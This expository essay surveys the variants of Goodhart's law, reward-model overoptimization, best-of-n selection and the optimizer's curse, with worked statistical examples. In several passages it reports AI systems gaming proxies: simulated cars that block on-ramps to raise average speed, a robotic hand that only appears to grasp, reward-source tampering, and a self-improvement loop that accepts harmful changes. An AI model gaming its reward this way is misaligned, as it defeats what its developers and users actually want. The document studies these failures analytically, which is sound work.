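# Regressional, Causal, Extremal and Adversarial Goodhart: Which Proxy Failures Have Bounded Costs

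## Goal, proxy and the four ways they come apart

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Anyone who wants something hard to measure, such as educated children or a helpful AI model, usually measures something close to it and tries to improve that instead. The measure can then rise while the thing they want stays the same or gets worse. This can happen for several reasons, and how much harm it does depends on the reason.

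Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money to control inflation, and each country tended to pick whichever definition of money had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Goodhart noticed, as he recalled in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdown looked worst for the definitions the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. Others took it seriously, and in 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording most people now know: "When a measure becomes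 a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached much the same view in the same decade by studying social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, a scheme in Texarkana paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers.

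Goodhart and Campbell each wrote about a specific problem, and later writers applied both laws more broadly. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant restated the four more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) and divided some of them further. They define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse.

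### Goal, proxy, selection, intervention

The goal, V, is what the person choosing or training wants, expressed as a number for each possible outcome. The proxy, U, is the measurable stand-in that this person optimizes. The error, X, is the difference between the two, so U = V + X. This equation requires the proxy and the goal to share a scale, and many don't. Height, for example, is measured in centimetres, but basketball skill is not. Converting both to percentiles solves this problem. A player in the top 1% for height but only the top 20% for skill then has a large positive error.

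Optimization pressure is how strongly someone pushes outcomes toward high values of U. A coach who takes the tallest of ten million applicants applies much more of it than one who takes the tallest of ten. Manheim and Garrabrant represent this pressure with a threshold c. The person in charge accepts only outcomes whose proxy value is at least c, so raising c raises the pressure.

Both coaches are selecting, which means they choose among existing people without changing anyone's height or skill. A coach who hands out thick-soled shoes before the measuring is intervening, which means acting on the world to change the proxy value. Correlation is enough for selection to help, but an intervention helps only if the proxy, or whatever the intervention acts on, is a cause of the goal. Selecting tall people therefore gives a group with more good players than average, while putting people in thick-soled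 shoes does not.

### The four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. A high value of the proxy U usually comes partly from a high value of the goal V and partly from high noise X, so selecting on U selects for both. Height helps in basketball, but the best player in the example from *Goodhart Taxonomy* is only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. A coach who drafts by height still gets a better team than one who drafts at random, but not as good a team as the heights suggested. Garrabrant calls this by far the most benign of the four mechanisms and also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same.

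Causal Goodhart comes from intervention. A proxy can correlate with a goal because the goal causes it or because a third factor causes both, and in either case an intervention can raise the proxy without affecting the goal. In Garrabrant's example, someone who wants to be taller notices that skilled basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Height is the goal and skill is the proxy, and practice improves skill without increasing height. The thick-soled shoes are the same mistake with height as the proxy and skill as the goal. Garrabrant's test for this mechanism is to ask whether the problem would disappear if one found a case with a high proxy value instead of producing one. If so, it was causal. Manheim and Garrabrant draw separate causal diagrams for several versions of this mechanism.

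Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres). He reached that height because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball at all. In this example of extremal Goodhart, the relation between height and skill among people of ordinary height doesn't support predictions about Wadlow, because his height didn't come from more of what makes other players tall. The thin data at that extreme would not have revealed the problem, since so few people are near nine feet tall that all of them could be hopeless players without noticeably changing the correlation in the population. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In regressional Goodhart,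 the old relation still holds at the top of the scale, with individuals scattered around it, whereas in extremal Goodhart the relation itself has changed.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal, W. This agent learns that somebody is selecting on the proxy, U, and arranges for high values of U to coincide with high values of W. For example, aspiring professionals who know that scouts look for height can lie about their height. The players want contracts, the scouts want skill, and the team has limited places. Once enough players lie, the listed heights depend on how badly each player wants the job and how little lying bothers them, and the correlation with skill that the scouts relied on disappears. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who already had such goals from those who acquired them because someone offered a reward.

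Manheim and Garrabrant note that these mechanisms often occur together. A scout who hires the tallest person on a very long list of self-reported heights may get a liar, a man in thick shoes or someone with a pituitary disorder, and will in any case have selected for errors that overstate height. One mechanism can also make another more likely. Garrabrant notes that an adversary can manipulate the few cases with extreme proxy values more easily than all of them, so a search that goes far into the extremes makes the adversary's work easier.

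Demski and Garrabrant think that, roughly, the four kinds of failure appear at successively higher levels of optimization, in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Their reasons are sensible, since weak optimization may never leave the familiar range and an adversary may prefer to wait until the testing is over. But they argue for this order without measuring it, and the basketball example already casts doubt on it, because a player can lie about his height to a scout who is barely selecting at all.

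### Objections to the division

One complaint is that regressional Goodhart is not what Goodhart was talking about. He described monetary relations that broke down, whereas regressional Goodhart occurs even when a relation is noisy but stable. If height predicts skill with some scatter, it still does so among the tallest applicants, and the scout's only error was to expect too much. Goodhart's later work supports the complaint. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models only adversarial Goodhart. In its game, a statistician fits a prediction formula to clean data and publishes it, and the people it scores then alter their inputs, at some cost to themselves, to get a better score. Demski and Garrabrant likewise say that people usually have the adversarial kind in mind, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match the original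 discussions.

The complaint is right about the history, but it is a weaker argument for dropping the category. Every proxy contains noise, and we have to know how much disappointment noise alone produces before we blame the rest on something worse.

A second objection is that the definition of the adversarial category refers to an agent with aims, while the other three definitions refer only to statistical and causal relations between quantities. Categories that rest on different kinds of fact are hard to distinguish, and it is hard to show that they cover every case. Manheim and Garrabrant in effect grant this when they write that other agents cause failures resembling any of the earlier types. Demski and Garrabrant, for example, cannot decide whether an AI system that tampers with the source of its own reward is an extremal case, a causal case or a fifth type.

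In *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, Mateusz tries to sort the failures by a single principle, tracing each one to a mistake about which things influence which in a causal model, the form of the influence, or the random part. Causal Goodhart is then a mistake of the first kind, extremal Goodhart is a special case of the second, and adversarial Goodhart is just an environment that differs from the one in which somebody learned the model. This is tidier, but it doesn't distinguish an environment that changes for unrelated reasons from an agent who knows the proxy and seeks out its weak points. That distinction affects how much harm the failure can do.

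The labels have since changed in meaning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, calls a failure regressional when a correlation that held in training degrades under optimization, as when an agent pushed hard for speed writes fast but unmaintainable code. That failure would be extremal under Garrabrant's definitions. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) also uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks at the optimum. Garrabrant's conclusion that regressional Goodhart is benign does not apply to either paper's use of the term.

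El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify cases by result instead of mechanism. They call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Knowing the mechanism is not always enough to tell which of the two will occur.

### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

When developers train AI models, the proxy is often a model too. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can look at two answers and say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these preferences in two stages, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as reward modelling and fine-tuning. In the first, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a network, the reward model, to give the preferred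 answer the higher score. In the second, an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers need far fewer human judgements this way, because the reward model supplies the scores during training.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If r and r′ are the scores of two answers, it sets the probability that a person prefers the first at

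1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′)).

An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores affects these chances, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

The reward model's score is the proxy U, and what people want from the answer is the goal V. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates two layers of error between them. The reward model can mispredict human judgements, and those judgements can fail to reflect what the judges want. The paper's example of the second is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

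A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged. One draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This method only selects among answers, and n measures the selection pressure. The unmodified model that produces the answers is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions are answers.

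Researchers measure how far optimization has moved a model from its reference policy using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability of an answer y under the reference policy and q(y) is its probability after optimization, the KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from the optimized policy. It is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every answer the optimized policy gives has become e (about 2.7) times as likely as before, the divergence is one nat.

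For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Rank the possible answers by score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An answer at u wins only if the other n − 1 draws all fall below it, so best-of-n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it is in a single draw. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The distance is the average of this logarithm over winning answers, for which log u averages −1/n, so it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. At n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.62 nats. The distance grows very slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 5.9 nats at 1,000 and about 10 at 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues used.

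The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Drawing more candidates can at most raise the better answer's probability from one half to 1, a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true value when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, as with long free-form text.

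KL divergence tracks optimization pressure well within one method, but not across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n does, both to improve answers and to over-optimize them, so 3.62 nats of best-of-n is a good deal more optimization than 3.62 nats of reinforcement learning. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, and some very small changes alter its behaviour a great deal.

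## What it means for the cost of a proxy to be bounded

When a coach drafts players by height, the cost of the proxy depends on whether we compare his team with the team he expected from the players' heights, the best team available, or a random team.

### Overestimate, regret and harm

The overestimate is the proxy value of the chosen option minus its goal value. Since U = V + X, this is the option's error X. Decision analysts call the same gap, with its sign reversed, the postdecision surprise. Regret is the goal value of the best available option minus that of the chosen one. Harm is the goal value without any optimization minus that of the chosen option, so it is negative when the optimization did some good. When chance plays a part, all three are averages.

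Suppose a school tries four tutoring programmes on small groups of pupils and adopts the one with the best trial result. The goal is the gain in exam points a programme would bring across the whole school, and the proxy is its gain in the trial.

| Programme | True gain (V) | Error (X) | Trial result (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | +6 | 13 |
| C | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 1 |

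The school adopts B, expecting 13 points, and gets 7, so the overestimate is 13 − 7 = 6. Programme A would have brought 10, so the regret is 10 − 7 = 3. Choosing a programme at random would have brought 6 on average, so the harm is 6 − 7 = −1, which means the school did better by using the trials than it would have done, on average, by ignoring them.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study this situation in commercial experiments, where a firm tests several versions of something and keeps the winner. They show that the overestimate is always the regret plus the amount by which the winning score exceeds the true value of the best option. For the school, this is 3 + (13 − 10) = 6 points. They also point out that regret depends only on which option is picked, not on the forecast of its value. If the school learned to subtract 6 points from every trial result, it would forecast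 B's gain perfectly but still choose B. In their simulations, choosing by the uncorrected averages worked best whenever the treatments differed, but other methods forecast the winner's performance better unless the differences were large.

Correcting the overestimate need not reduce regret. Demski and Garrabrant write that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Bayesian correction pulls each score toward the value expected beforehand. If the options looked alike beforehand and the measurements are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their order, so one still chooses the same option.

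Regret and harm are more closely related. Regret minus harm always equals the possible gain, which is the value of the best option minus the value without optimization. The school could have gained 4 points but gained 1, so its regret was 3. Harm therefore begins when regret exceeds the possible gain. Regret and harm rise and fall together while the set of options stays the same. But when the set grows, as in best-of-n, each new candidate may raise the value of the best one available, so regret can keep growing even though the chosen option is always better than a random draw.

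### Harm compared with what?

To measure harm, one has to decide what would have happened otherwise. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximizing a proxy does damage, gives an example. Someone values happiness and beauty equally, so the true value is the sum of the two, but they can measure only happiness. With limited resources, the best achievable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64, while maximizing happiness alone leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. A person who started with 2 of each gains 0.25, while a person who started with 3 of each loses 1.75. Both end in the same state, so both have the same regret, the shortfall from the best achievable total, of about 2.4.

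For a trained AI model, the obvious comparison is with the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for a proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, provided the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted this threshold because a merely mediocre result does not seem to count as reward hacking.

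In one experiment, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers in a traffic simulator. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The base policy's true reward was about −2,280. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached −930, and the policy trained on speed got −57,380. If −930 is the best attainable, the most a policy could gain over the base policy was 1,350, and training on speed lost 55,100, about forty times as much.

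A developer may count training as a failure even when it does no harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a policy "catastrophic" when it has arbitrarily high reward but no more utility than the base model. The reward then overestimates utility without limit, and training achieves none of the possible gain. But the model is no worse than before, so "catastrophic" here does not mean a disaster.

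### Four meanings of "bounded"

A bounded cost can mean that the loss levels off as optimization pressure grows, but the level it reaches can still be the worst possible outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, and values of 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which one train makes an unnecessary turn. If both trains turn, they crash, which has a value of 0. The agent assigns the same values as people to the first three outcomes, but it assigns 1.0 to the crash.

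One way to represent pressure is to multiply the starting probability of each state by e^(k·g), where g is the agent's value for that state, and then rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1. Cross and colleagues call this a Boltzmann optimizer. A larger k means more pressure. If the four states start out equally likely, the expected human value falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.486 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. The harm levels off at 0.5, but only because a crash is almost certain by then and no state is worse.

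"Bounded" can also mean that the loss remains a fixed share of the gain, however large both become. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a simple model of this kind, in which an optimizer picks the highest-scoring of N candidates and the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ. A fraction ρ² of the gain in score is then real improvement, and the remaining 1 − ρ² is waste. With a correlation of 0.9, the waste is 19%, whether the search covers ten candidates or a billion. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, regret is also a constant share of the possible gain, though a different one. The loss grows without limit in this model, but every increase in optimization pressure still brings more of the goal. Saying that regret stays below 100% of the possible gain is the same as saying that optimization does no harm.

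A third meaning is that the loss has a ceiling because the goal has a limited range. If V always lies between 0 and 1, no choice can lose more than 1, though a loss that large may mean that everyone is dead. This ceiling holds for every proxy, so we can't learn from it how a proxy fails. All the results of Cross and colleagues are for goals with a limited range. They call an agent's values catastrophic if optimizing for them drives human value to its lowest possible level in the limit, whatever the starting probabilities and the optimizer. The railway agent meets this definition with a total harm of only 0.5. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, likewise keep the true reward between −1 and 1. They count anything below a certain threshold as catastrophic, and tie that threshold to what an uninformed policy would achieve.

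The size of a capped loss also depends on the scale used to measure it. Neth repeats the happiness and beauty example but passes the total t through the function 1/(1 + e^−t), which maps every value to between 0 and 1. The person who started with 3 of each now loses about 0.012 instead of 1.75, although the world ends up in the same state. Neth uses the example to show that a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. It also shows that a small loss on a bounded scale need not mean little harm.

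The opposite claim, that a proxy can be arbitrarily costly, must be stated just as carefully. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about many attributes of the world and an AI system whose proxy mentions only some of them. They call the problem u-costly if fully optimizing the proxy is guaranteed to bring the person's utility down to u or lower. They prove that, under a condition on preferences and resources, the problem is u-costly for any u, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

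But in their model every attribute has a minimum, and utility can't fall below its value when all the attributes are at their minimums, so the loss in any one world is bounded. "Arbitrarily" means that a loss of any size occurs in some possible world, not that the loss in one world keeps growing as pressure increases. Neth objects on similar grounds that the theorem doesn't show proxy optimization makes things worse in a given case. The person who started with 2 of each came out slightly ahead because beauty could not go below zero.

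Finally, a loss may be small at the optimization pressure people actually apply, even if it has no upper bound. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to disappoint. In the textbook example, reproduced in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, every option has a true value of zero, and the estimates differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is on average 0.85 too high, and the highest of thirty is about 2 too high.

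If the noise follows a bell curve, the average overestimate in this illustration is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations for n options. This expression has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. It is about 4.7 for the 60,000 candidates that Gao and colleagues used, and about 19.2 for 10^80 candidates, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. If each standard deviation of error loses a penny, the average loss even then is at most about 19 cents, so the lack of a bound doesn't matter in practice. Regret and harm are zero throughout this illustration because all the options are equally good.

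A loss that is small today can still be unbounded. At k = 1, the railway agent's loss is only 0.014, and someone who tested it at that pressure would have little reason to expect a crash. Relying on low pressure therefore requires knowing how the loss grows and who controls the pressure.

### The thesis to test

The four mechanisms suggest a simple thesis: regressional failure is cheap, while causal, extremal and adversarial failure can cost without limit.

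*Goodhart Taxonomy* supports the first half. Garrabrant judges regressional Goodhart to be by far the most benign of the four types, though the hardest to avoid. He reasons that someone who faces only this problem should still choose the option with the highest proxy value, because on average it will be better than options with lower values.

This is a claim about harm. Regressional Goodhart is not especially benign when measured by the overestimate, because the disappointment tends to grow as one searches through more candidates. Garrabrant's reason does not show that regret is small either. As he notes, the option with the highest proxy value will often not have the highest goal value.

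The second half of the thesis needs rewording, because no mechanism can do unlimited damage when the goal has a limited range. More carefully stated, causal, extremal and adversarial failure can worsen with optimization pressure until the goal reaches its lowest possible value. If there is no lowest value, the expected goal value may fall without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) lists this case alongside milder outcomes, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls benign. The corresponding claim for regressional failure is that no amount of pressure makes the expected result worse than no optimization.

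There are reasons to doubt both halves of this claim. Garrabrant's advice to choose the option with the highest proxy score works only if a higher score always means a higher expected goal value, which isn't true under some kinds of noise. The mechanisms described as harmful don't always do harm either. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that in some causal cases, an intervention can fail to raise the goal without lowering it. For example, the person who took up basketball to grow taller lost only the time spent practising.

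## Regression to the mean when choosing by a noisy proxy

Garrabrant advises taking the option with the highest proxy value when noise is the only problem. This advice is easiest to check when the goal V and the error X are independent and each normally distributed.

### The normal case

Let m be the average of V, and suppose the errors average zero, so that the proxy U also averages m. Let

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

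which is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the goal. Now subtract kU from V and call the remainder R. The covariance of V with U is Var(V), because X is independent of V. The covariance of kU with U is k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is also Var(V). So R has no correlation with U. Among jointly normal quantities, no correlation means independence, and R therefore has the same average, (1 − k)m, at every value of U. Adding kU back gives the expected goal value of an option whose proxy value is u:

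E[V | U = u] = m + k(u − m).

If the goal and the error have equal variances, k is 1/2, and an option that scores 10 points above the mean is, on average, only 5 points better than the mean. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Gao and colleagues prove the same formula and use it to interpret their reward-model experiments. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) points out that breeders use the same rule to predict the result of selection. If the chosen parents exceed the herd average by S, their offspring exceed it by h²S, where h² is the heritable share of the variation.

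More noise makes k smaller, but k stays above zero as long as the goal varies at all. The expected goal value therefore always rises with the proxy, so choosing by the proxy is never worse on average than choosing at random, however strong the optimization pressure.

This last result doesn't depend on the bell curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* poses it as an exercise for any independent error. To prove it, suppose someone accepts only options with a proxy value of at least c. Among options with a given error x, they accept those whose goal value is at least c − x. For every x, discarding the lowest goal values can't lower the average. Selecting by the proxy therefore can't lower the average goal value when the error is independent, though a heavy-tailed error can still reduce the gain to nothing.

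### Best-of-n with equal variances

Let V and X both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a random pick is worth 0 on average and the proxy has variance 2. Write M for the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest proxy value among n candidates averages √2·M, and the V of that candidate averages half as much, M/√2. If we could choose by V directly, we would get M on average.

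| Candidates | Highest proxy value | Goal value obtained | Best goal value available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Rounding accounts for small discrepancies. The overestimate is as large as the goal value obtained, because the two variances are equal. All the columns grow in proportion, so regret is always 29% of the best value available. In general, if ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, best-of-n obtains a fraction ρ of the best available value and loses 1 − ρ. Here ρ is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

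The regret is unbounded in absolute terms. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in best-of-n sampling, cites the classical result that M gets arbitrarily close to its bound of √(2 ln n) as n grows, so the regret also keeps growing, but very slowly. With a trillion candidates, the regret would be about 2.1 and the goal value obtained about 5.0. Stopping at ten candidates would keep the regret down to 0.45 but give up nearly four units of goal value.

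### Why the tails come apart

The candidate with the highest score is usually not the best one. Gregory Lewis, writing as Thrasymachus, explained why in *Why the tails come apart* (2014). The players with the fastest recorded tennis serves, for example, are good players but not the very best of their time. Extremal Goodhart could explain this if players who concentrate on serving neglect the rest of their game. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common but doubts that they explain every case, since the pattern appears almost everywhere. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander illustrates the pattern with grip and arm strength, which correlate strongly even though the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip.

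Lewis explains this by plotting many options as points, with the proxy on the horizontal axis and the goal on the vertical. If the two correlate imperfectly, the points fill a tilted ellipse. An ellipse has no corner at its upper right, so its rightmost point, which has the highest proxy value, lies somewhat below its highest point. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse narrower, but it still has no corner.

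The expected goal value at each proxy value lies on the line joining the leftmost and rightmost points of the ellipse. The long axis of the ellipse is steeper, so reading the expected value off it is too optimistic, as a reader of Lewis's post pointed out. When V and X have equal variances, the correct line rises by k = 0.5 for each unit of proxy, while the long axis rises by 0.62.

Counting people explains the same thing. Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 will be three above. None of the ten is likely to be two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but about eleven of the 500 should be. Each of those eleven has a total of five across the two traits, compared with about four for a typical member of the smarter group.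 The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, although the smarter group is richer on average.

Another reader applied this to basketball, comparing the ten best players among the 1,000 tallest Americans aged 20 to 34 with the ten best among the next 100,000. The reader estimated that the two teams would be about equally good, because the first group's height advantage of about four inches roughly offsets the second group's hundredfold advantage in size. A scout who looks only at the very tallest people therefore misses many good players. But this doesn't help a scout who knows only the applicants' heights, and Lewis concludes that "your best bet remains your estimate."

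As the number of candidates grows, the chance of picking the best one falls, but the quality of the pick keeps rising. In the example with equal variances, the higher-scoring of two candidates is the better one 75% of the time. The chance of picking the best drops toward zero in larger pools because the maxima of two imperfectly correlated normal variables become independent in very large samples.

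### The optimizer's curse

So far the options have been random draws from a population. Smith and Winkler instead start from a fixed set of options, each with a true value and an estimate that is right on average. The estimate of the chosen option is still too high on average. The highest estimate is never lower than the estimate of the truly best option, which on average equals that option's true value. So the highest estimate averages at least the best true value, which is at least the true value of the chosen option. It follows that the average overestimate is at least as large as the average regret, the value lost when noise leads someone to miss the best option. Measuring the average overestimate therefore gives an upper limit on the average regret. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, without assuming a bell curve.

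The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. With no spacing, the average overestimate is 0.85 and the chance of choosing the best option is one in three, though all three options are then equally good. With a spacing of 1, the overestimate falls to 0.54 and the chance of a correct choice rises to 73%. With a spacing of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a spacing of 1, which made the curse seem to fade faster than it does.

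The statistician Andrew Gelman, comparing Smith and Winkler's work with similar work of his own, stresses that the mistake in the optimizer's curse is to take the winning estimate at face value. The decision itself may still be the best one possible given the evidence.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian correction toward the prior mean, the value one expected before looking at the evidence. In the normal case the corrected estimate is

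k × estimate + (1 − k) × prior mean,

with the same k as before. This is simply the regression formula again, used as a forecast.

In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal tried this on a simulated charity evaluator. The true effects of 30 programmes varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors had a standard deviation of 50. The top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. Here k is 100²/(100² + 50²) = 0.8, so the correction reduces an estimate of 250 lives to 200. After this correction, the evaluator was as likely to underestimate the winner as to overestimate it.

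The corrected estimate is the posterior mean, the average goal value given the prior and the evidence. If the proxy equals the posterior mean, the average overestimate is zero, whatever rule people use to choose. Given the evidence, the rule picks a particular option, and that option's score is by definition its expected goal value. This is true for every possible body of evidence, so it is also true on average.

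Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean also maximizes expected goal value given the evidence, so no other rule using the same evidence does better on average. It does at least as well on average as picking at random or, if the status quo is an option, keeping it, which rules out harm on average. Some regret remains, and only better evidence can reduce it.

All of this requires the right prior. Suppose titotal's evaluator believes that true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives when the actual figure is 50. The correct k is then 0.5, and the estimate of 250 should become 125. The evaluator instead reduces it only to 200 and still expects 75 lives too many.

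In practice, people usually have to infer the prior from the estimates. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors, so subtracting the error variance, if it is known, gives the variance of the true values. *SAGE* (2026), which describes an automated search for better prompts, does roughly this. The true effects of the changes it tested had an average of 1.0 percentage points and a standard deviation of about 1.9, while the typical measurement error was about 3.1 points. This makes k about 0.28. If a change measured as a 5-point improvement with typical noise, the best estimate of its true effect was only about 2 points.

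This is harder to do outside controlled experiments. A charity evaluator never observes the true effects, and titotal notes that the errors of similar programmes are often correlated, which weakens the curse and makes the standard correction too strong. A badly chosen correction can do more damage than the curse. GiveWell, which recommends charities by cost-effectiveness, doesn't explicitly correct for the curse but does discount weak evidence. The evidence for deworming comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment, and GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit by 0.13.

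A simpler way to get an unbiased forecast needs no prior. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests using one proxy to choose and a second, with independent errors, to estimate the value of the choice. The school that picked tutoring programme B because it scored 13 points in its trial could test B again on other pupils. On average, the second result would equal B's true value of 7, since the school didn't choose B for its luck in the second trial. But if the school repeated all four trials and switched to whichever programme did best in the second round, it would be selecting on noise again.

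### When the options are not equally noisy

When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking them toward the mean can change the order of the options, so the option with the highest score may not be the best choice.

Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two programmes. Before any study, each had an expected effect of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives. Careful trials of programme A have an error of 50 lives, and a rough calculation for programme B has an error of 200.

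| | Estimate | k | Expected true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 150 | 0.8 | 120 |
| Programme B | 300 | 0.2 | 60 |

Garrabrant would advise choosing B, which has half the expected benefit of A. There is about a 73% chance that A is the better programme. B would be the better choice only if its estimate were more than four times A's.

titotal ran a larger version with 15 programmes of each type. Taking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative programme 93% of the time, and this was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes and took the best-looking of the well-tested ones saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinking each estimate by its own k did best of all. This doesn't mean that speculative programmes are worse. In the simulation they were just as good on average, but their scores contained much less information.

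If the evaluator doesn't know which estimates are noisy, a higher score can be a bad sign. In an evenly mixed pool with titotal's numbers, a programme with an estimate of 200 has an expected effect of about 85 lives, but one with an estimate of 350 has an expected effect of only about 80, because an estimate that high almost certainly came from a rough calculation. In a 2012 paper that a commenter cites in a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, Denrell and Liu similarly concluded that the top performers are not the best ones when reliability varies enough between options.

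Both of these failures increase regret, but neither does harm, since the evaluator still does better than by picking at random. Harm becomes possible when the noisiest options are also the worst. Suppose nine options have a value of 0 and are estimated without error. A tenth has a value of −10, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 100. The tenth option has the highest estimate whenever its error exceeds 10, which happens 46% of the time. Choosing the highest estimate therefore yields −4.6 on average, while a random pick yields −1. The proof that independent noise does no harm doesn't apply because the size of the error depends on the option's value.

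Making no change is often an option whose value is known without noise, and it may be better than the average alternative. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a system that tests changes to itself and accepts any that appear to improve its score. Suppose a change makes the system one point worse, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one point. The system accepts this change about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is on average 1.53 points too high, so the change looks like a gain of about half a point. If most proposals are harmful, the system can get worse through a series of apparent improvements. Shrinking each result toward the average effect of past proposals would prevent much of this, because the system would no longer accept a change on the basis of a small measured gain.

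### When the overestimate itself is costly

An overestimate is harmless if no decision depends on its size. A coach who has already decided to draft one player, and only wants to know which, loses nothing by expecting too much of the player he picks. The overestimate matters when the forecast also determines how much to pay or whether to draft anyone.

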